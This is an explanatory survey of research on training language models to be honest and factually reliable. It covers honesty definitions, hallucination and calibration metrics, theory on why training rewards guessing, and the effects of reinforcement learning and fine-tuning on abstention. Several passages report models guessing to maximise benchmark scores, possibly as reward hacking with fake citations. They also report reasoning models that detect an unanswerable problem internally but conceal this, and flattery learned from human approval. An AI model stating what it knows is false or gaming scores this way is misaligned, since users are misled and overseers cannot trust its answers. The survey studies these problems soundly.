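# Training language models to be honest and factually reliable: methods, results and the limits of single objectives

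## What honesty and factual reliability mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one short fragment at a time, each time picking a fragment that its training has made likely. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Models therefore produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact, and they can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Developers and researchers try to reduce the problem by training models further. They want models to state fewer falsehoods, but also to be ready to answer "I don't know", to express confidence that matches how often they are right, and to say what they believe. A model can improve on one of these goals and get worse on another, so a claim that a training method "improves honesty" means little unless the reader knows what was measured.

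### Truth, belief and confidence

A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia has given a true answer, however it produced it. A model that has absorbed a common mistake from its training text may answer "Sydney", which is false but is what the model believes. A third model might get about 70% of such questions right and answer "Canberra, and I am about 70% sure". Its confidence matches its record, and would match equally well on the questions it gets wrong.

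Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave definitions that keep truth and belief apart. For every statement S:

- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A model that is honest and free from delusion will be truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. If someone instructs that same model to mislead a user and it answers "Canberra", it says something true that it does not believe. A model can also be right by luck. If it guesses the birthday of a person it has no information about, it will be right about once in 365 tries, and a grader who sees only the correct answer will mistake the guess for knowledge.

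Saying that a network has "beliefs" needs some justification. According to Evans and colleagues, the beliefs that a method ascribes to a system should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uses a criterion that is easier to check. It counts a model's answer as a belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive and answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Researchers cannot test a model's honesty without some such insight into what it takes to be true, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research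 Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" in that case.

This difficulty is one reason Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard for AI systems. A checker can compare a statement with the world without examining the system that made it. They also worried that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. And in a network of AI components, there may be no component that disbelieved what the whole network said, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false.

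Truthfulness is hard to judge because the people who check statements don't know every truth either. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed penalising only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Questions whose answers can't be labelled true or false are a separate problem. The proposal seems a reasonable public standard, but it is incomplete for training because a truth label doesn't show whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. A model that believes a falsehood needs better knowledge or more caution, while a model that states what it believes to be false has presumably learned that doing so is rewarded.

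Much of the literature uses the word "honesty" more broadly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, found a range of competing definitions and reduced them to two requirements: the model recognises what it knows and what it doesn't, and it expresses what it knows faithfully. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and declines the rest, and they use whether it answers correctly as a proxy for what it knows. The model that sincerely says "Sydney" fails by that definition because it should have declined. The property Yang and colleagues measure is closer to factual reliability, which means how far a model's statements agree with the world and how far it avoids asserting what it does not know.

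Both halves of that definition matter because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a system with no beliefs and no statements is trivially truthful, honest and undeluded. A useful measure therefore has to count what a model fails to say as well as what it gets wrong.

### The stages of training

Developers can influence these properties at four stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge there, along with the errors in the text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers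 combine and repeat the later stages in various orders. Yang and colleagues describe everything after pretraining as a loop in which a "value function" assigns each response a number and training adjusts the model to raise it. They also note that honesty is awkward to train this way because, while people decide which responses are harmful, the boundary between known and unknown depends on the individual model. "I don't know" can therefore be the right example answer for one model and the wrong one for another.

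### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that measures how readily a model produces plausible-sounding misinformation, prompted much of the early work. Scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated common misconceptions more often, but later rose with still larger models. Ren and colleagues cite this reversal as a warning against mistaking accuracy for honesty.

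The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer). To tell the two apart, a grader has to count correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*) separately. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions and no answer is partly correct.

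| | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | | 60 / 36 / 4 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| Accuracy | *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 24 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong share of answers given | *i* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 37.5% | 16.7% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B does better on every other measure. Someone who checks each answer before using it might reasonably prefer A, because it gives more correct answers, while someone who acts on the answers unchecked would be better off with B.

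The net score depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses one point, a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of *k* points, A scores 60 − 36*k* and B scores 50 − 10*k*, so B leads whenever *k* exceeds about 0.38. The ranking is fairly robust here, but a different penalty could easily reverse it if the two models were closer together.

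Model A's hallucination rate of 90% means that it gave wrong answers to 36 of the 40 questions it failed to get right, not that 90% of all its answers are false. The denominator shrinks as a model learns more, so the rate can rise even when the model makes no new errors. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 20 of the 40 questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 70 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its net score rises to 60, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 20% to 33%. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer has a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it should be reported alongside accuracy.

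None of these measures shows whether B abstained on the right questions. To judge that, Yang and colleagues estimate what the model could have answered by comparing it before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct answers that the trained model now declines to give. Their prudence score is the share of abstentions among the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training. If B is A after this training, and B's 50 correct answers are all among A's 60, then B has withdrawn 10 correct answers, an over-conservativeness of 16.7%. On the 40 questions that A could not answer, B abstains on 30 and errs on 10, a prudence of 75%. Yang and colleagues average prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, which gives B an "honesty score" of about 79%.

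### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, makes the widest use of these counts to compare released models. Its first edition has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or answerable only with the source text at hand. Each question calls for a short, exact answer such as a name, date or number. The model under test has no search tool and is told that abstaining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if confident.

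A second language model grades the answers. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it doesn't know the exact value, the answer counts as not attempted. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the net score in the table above. The first edition called it the Omniscience Index. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defends the penalty for errors on the grounds that a made-up fact benefits nobody, whereas in other work, such as writing code, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

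Jackson and colleagues concede that their index has a weakness, because a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. I think the choice of questions is a bigger reason for caution, and that most people who quote such scores don't mention it.

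The agent tested candidates against leading models and kept the set hard, so a hallucination rate measured on it does not measure how often a model errs on everyday questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The current description, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the formulas and renames the index "Net Score".

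The company's overall Intelligence Index uses the same counts but scores accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate separately, giving accuracy twice the weight. A model that never answers therefore gets a third of the available credit, whereas the net score would give it zero.

### Long answers and stated confidence

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so it is hard to grade as simply right or wrong. To measure claim-level precision, evaluators split the answer into separate factual claims and check each one. If a biography makes 20 claims and a checker verifies 15, its precision is 75%. A one-sentence answer that makes only a safe claim can score 100%, so precision means little without a measure of how much information the answer gives.

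Abstention also forces a model to treat 45% and 5% confidence alike. When a model attaches a probability to each answer, researchers can test its calibration. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Li and colleagues describe two standard measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) over all answers. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81.

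The squaring has a purpose. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *r*, the expected Brier score is

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's choice of *r* affects only the first term, which vanishes when *r* equals *q*. The model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

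Expected calibration error works on groups of answers. It sorts them into buckets of equal width by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. Model A shows how the two measures can part ways. It gave 96 answers, 60 of them right, and it could have attached confidence to them in several ways:

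| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.275 | 0.31 |
| 62.5% on every answer | 0 | 0.23 |
| 100% on 48 answers, all right; 25% on the other 48, of which 12 are right | 0 | 0.09 |

A model that states 62.5% every time is perfectly calibrated on these questions but doesn't help its user decide which answers to trust. A model that separates its strong answers from its weak ones gets a better Brier score, but not a better expected calibration error. Li and colleagues add that expected calibration error is sensitive to the width of the buckets and works less well when most answers fall into a few of them. Researchers who want to measure only the separation often use AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always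 states 62.5% scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the one that splits its answers between 100% and 25% scores 0.9.

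## Why the standard training objectives produce confident errors

Models repeat some falsehoods because their training text contains them, but removing those falsehoods from the text would not prevent models' other errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such errors to two stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that imitates true statements even where it cannot tell which ones are true. Later training could correct this, but most of the tests developers try to do well on give no credit for "I don't know".

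### Telling valid statements from errors

The mathematical part of the argument starts from a task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a text is valid or an error. They split a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Half of the test examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from *E*.

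A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The bound links its mistakes at sorting to its mistakes at writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error;
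- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model sorts wrongly;
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors;
- δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between how often the model generates texts that it would accept and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will generate it at least that often. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, which explains the factor of 2. If the model rejects valid texts, a small δ means that it must give the texts it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Little of that probability can go to valid texts, since there are only |*V*| of them and each rejected text gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes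 to errors.

If a model writes birthdays for 1,000 people it has learned nothing about, it spreads its probability evenly over 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. Each statement's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies them all as invalid and gets the valid half of the test wrong. With err_iiv at 0.5 and δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%. The bound is much less useful when there are few ways to be wrong. For a true-or-false question, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and the bound falls to zero, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

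All of this requires δ to be small, and the pretraining objective tends to make it so. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p̂*(*x*), where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives a training text *x*. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower this loss, so δ should be small in a well-trained model. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns how often the model writes something, at a single threshold, and not any confidence the model states. As evidence that base models (models fresh from pretraining) are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

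### Facts that appear only once

A misspelling breaks a pattern that appears many times in the training text, but a wrong birthday doesn't, because nothing else about a person determines the date. If the only evidence for a birthday is a single obituary, there is no second mention or general rule to distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. If the obituary is missing from the training text, there is no evidence at all.

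A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the share of facts that a training text leaves out, even though nobody can count them. The fraction of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once should expect to find new species far more often than one who has seen every species on her list dozens of times.

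Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A base model's error rate should be at least roughly the "singleton rate", the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This can hold even if the model memorises every birthday it saw once, because it can still err on people absent from its training data. The singleton rate indicates how many such people there are.

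The guarantee is approximate because the theorem subtracts some corrections, which for birthdays are 2/364, δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the sampling term alone is 12 percentage points, and the guarantee shrinks from 20% to less than 8%. With a billion, the term is half a point, which leaves about 19% if δ is negligible. Kalai and Vempala had published a simpler version in 2024, without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, interprets that version as claiming that a calibrated model must hallucinate once the missing share of facts is large enough, and that it does so at a rate close to that share.

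Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare the prediction with familiar cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*. Country capitals occur many times in large text collections, so the bound doesn't predict errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are also mentioned in many places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet models are well known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poorly suited to storing such records, just as they are poorly suited to counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, because models process text in fragments of several letters. The suggestion is plausible and consistent with the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate. But it also means that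 a low singleton rate does not guarantee that a model is reliable on a subject.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound concerns base models that fit their data. A program that answers questions from a stored table and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. It escapes the bound because its δ is large, since it abstains where the training text would have given an answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved model should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense, though it could still state its confidence accurately.

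Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the stronger claim that every computable model must hallucinate. Their proof lists all models and all inputs, then defines the true answer to each input as something other than the output of the model at the same position in the list. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Kalai and colleagues had rejected an earlier argument of this type by pointing to the question-and-answer table.

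The disagreement is largely about what counts as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues' proof‑based definition includes any output that differs from the true answer, even "I don't know". If a hallucination has to be a false statement presented as fact, the proof shows only that no model can answer every question correctly. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

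### Why guessing survives later training

Most benchmarks discourage developers from training models to abstain, because they award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If Model B from the previous section guessed at the 40 questions it declined, with a 10% chance of being right each time, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 54%, and its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 46.

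Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so the scoring can shape a model even when it is not the training reward. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not change much while the main tests still reward guessing. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores higher than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

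The *Nature* version includes an experiment on this point, in which Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent.

| | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score if each error loses one point |
|---|---|---|
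| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the penalty for an error and the score for an abstention in the question itself, and they want established benchmarks to adopt them.

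### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

With a correctness-only reward, the same arithmetic becomes the training signal, and an abstention never scores better than a wrong answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what this does to four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but the reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before and after training, they tested the models on questions that had no answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions and 246 altered competition problems.

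All four models abstained less on all three sets after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined at most 1% of any set after training. The training problems were all meant to be solvable, so the reward did not directly address unanswerable questions. The models seem to have carried over a habit of always producing an answer.

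Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, mostly by deleting or blurring information, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72% on a third set. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, changed little until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

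The 99% is less impressive than it looks because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. The remedy also depends on good data, and about 13% of the rewritten problems failed a manual check.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was a much broader test, with 20 models and 20 datasets that contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Asking for the missing detail counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses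 and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Model size hardly affected abstention, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models further trained in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. This 24% drop is the study's best-known result, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because both models learned to reason by imitating another model's worked solutions.

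Tülu 3 allowed a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Recall mostly improved through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, except on questions that lacked necessary context. It then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger version of the model. They hypothesize that the reward caused the drop, but their result covers only one family of models. Together with the drop that Shi and colleagues measured in four others, it makes a fairly strong case that rewarding only correctness weakens abstention, at least in open models of that period.

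### Incentive or ability

A model may answer wrongly because it cannot retrieve the fact or because it gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. It presents its own experiments as complementing their argument, not correcting it. The experiments compare obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

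Some other evidence points to incentives. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often include doubts in their working but then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models detect internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not state this in their answers. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when not to answer also raised abstention without a significant increase in needless abstentions. Training on human approval may add another incentive, since human raters prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes.

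Incentives cannot fully explain confident errors. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the four models in the table abstained more as the stakes rose. But when the penalty for each error was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered. They still overestimated their chances of being right. New scoring rules would remove a reason to guess, but a model also needs a usable estimate of how likely its answers are to be right. It needs some estimate of the stakes as well because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

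## Supervised fine-tuning: new facts and examples of admitted ignorance

The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning seldom know which facts the model has already learned. If an example gives the birthplace of a minor politician who was absent from the model's earlier training data, it trains the model to state a fact for which it has no basis. Several researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI in 2023, suspected that such examples teach models to make things up more generally. Developers can leave these examples out or replace the answers with "I don't know", but both approaches require them to find out first which facts the particular model has learned.

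### Sorting questions by repeated sampling

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a model each question many times and counted the correct answers. The model was a base version of Google's PaLM 2, and the questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions based on the Wikidata database. For each question they assembled ten prompts, each containing four other questions of the same kind with their answers. For every prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, which it forms by taking the most probable fragment at each step, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers put the question in one of four categories:

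- highly known, if all ten greedy answers are correct;
- maybe known, if some greedy answers are correct;
- weakly known, if no greedy answer is correct but at least one sampled answer is;
- unknown, if all 170 answers are wrong.

The capital of Toledo District, for instance, counted as "maybe known" because the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan. About 24% of the questions were "highly known", 23% "maybe known", 17% "weakly known" and 36% "unknown".

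A model could store a fact and still fail to give the correct answer in all 170 attempts, but this seems to have been rare. After fine-tuning on any of five datasets, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### What happens to old knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, at about the point when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. The peak generally came after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. By 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and its test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

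A linear formula describes the pattern well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown examples, learning all of them should therefore lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

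Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped at the peak, but a large difference if it continued. Unknown examples seem to do harm only once the model learns them. The harm also extended to types of question absent from the training data, where the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where an obscure place is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

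Average accuracy understates the damage, because the model could not answer many of the test questions even before fine-tuning. After training only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, the model answered 55.8% of highly known questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on highly known facts. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% against 40.5% for highly known facts, because the model got better at recalling facts of that kind and lost almost no accuracy on the rest. A developer who filters the data should therefore keep the facts that the model recalls unreliably.

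These results come from one model giving short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Gekhman worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication, but its measure is cleaner. It tested only highly known questions that were kept out of training, so almost every wrong answer was to a question the model could answer before. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

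Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how such errors arise in pretraining. They trained a small model (44 million parameters) on biographies of 64,000 invented people and checked its predictions for 16,000 others who were absent from the training text. Early in training, the model spread its probability according to how common each birthplace or employer was, which is the best strategy without information about the person. But as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to predict specific, wrong attributes for the absent people with too much confidence. Its confidence was still lower for them than for the people in the text, so its probabilities gave some indication of what it had learned.

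Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. It lost much of its old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. In the other two studies, performance on old facts improved at first, probably because the models were also learning the question-and-answer format. That improvement may have hidden some damage. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the pretraining text didn't cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding on maybe-known facts.

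### How the damage spreads

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked whether it matters which kind of fact is new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They used extra pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people and held back the other 1,000 as unknown. They then fine-tuned a baseline model on known facts of all four types, and four variants that each had one type made up entirely of unknown facts. They tested the models on people included in the extra pretraining but not in the fine-tuning.

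| Type of fact replaced with unknown facts | Baseline accuracy on that type | Accuracy after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 55% | 25% |
| Death year | 65% | 32% |
| Field of study | 52% | 24% |
| University | 44% | 18% |

Accuracy on the other three types fell by at most about three points. On real Wikidata questions, accuracy fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether a type still contained some known facts. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of a type's known facts with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown facts dominated. When they also removed the remaining known facts, it fell sharply, even if they had added only a few unknown ones. A small batch of wholly unfamiliar material can therefore do more damage than its share of the dataset suggests. Larger models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters still lost 81%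 and 74% of their baseline accuracy, respectively, on the affected type.

The wording of the questions also affected how far the damage spread. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, and then tested the models on variants of those questions about known people. Performance fell by 26% on the original questions and by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. It fell by 7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

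Kaplan and colleagues found a comparable effect for names. They trained a model on the countries of invented places. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on the real places in the test by 39 points, but training on identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. In another test, with 10,000 facts, they replaced parts of the invented names with fragments of identifiers. The more the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities before training, the more it forgot, from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 10.3 points for full names.

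This makes it unlikely that the model runs out of storage capacity, since a million identifiers need storage too. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the result also counts against a learned habit of making things up, because the identifier examples reward that habit just as much. That inference seems weaker to me, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like the unfamiliar names in its training data, which would produce the same gradient. The internal measurements are better evidence. The model's representations of the test places shifted by about 5% in the first epoch with either kind of name, but went on to shift by 11% only when the invented names resembled real ones.

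Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as a store of associations. Each subject has an internal vector *k*, its key, and each answer *y* has an output direction *u*ᵧ. A training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by approximately

η × ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_new, *k*_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor determines which old facts the step disturbs. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so it has little effect. The disturbances add up over many new facts, and the model forgets an old fact when a wrong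 answer overtakes the right one. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account that predicts which facts suffer more, not by how much.

Interference between facts can explain why a model loses something it knew, but a habit of guessing may still explain what it writes when it doesn't know the answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response imitates the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in the training data.

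### Preventing the losses

The easiest remedies are to stop training early or to filter out unknown facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took care to match their fine-tuning examples to the model's pretraining knowledge. Early stopping is harder when the data mixes many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point. Neither remedy helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

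Kaplan and colleagues tested two alternatives, one of which is to freeze part of the network. These language models alternate between attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of the factual knowledge. If training updates only the attention layers, the model can learn the task without learning many new facts.

The other alternative is self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts but limits how far its predictions drift. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the answer format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with an extra term in the loss:

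total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × divergence from the saved copy

The divergence compares the probabilities that the model and the copy assign to each possible next fragment. The method makes this comparison on the fine-tuning examples, so it needs no pretraining data.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all layers | 95% | 78% |
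| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation, all layers | within 1.5 points of standard | 91% |
| Known facts only, all layers | none offered | 96% |

Penalising changes to the model's weights worked less well than penalising changes to its predictions. The weight penalties that Kaplan and colleagues tried left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%.

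They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. The share of its responses that another language model judged better than reference responses rose from 39% to 51% with standard training and to 52% with self-distillation, but only to 47% when they updated just the attention layers. Accuracy on old facts fell from 82% to 80% with standard training, but rose to 85% with self-distillation and 86% with attention-only training. Self-distillation therefore lowered neither measure for this small model.

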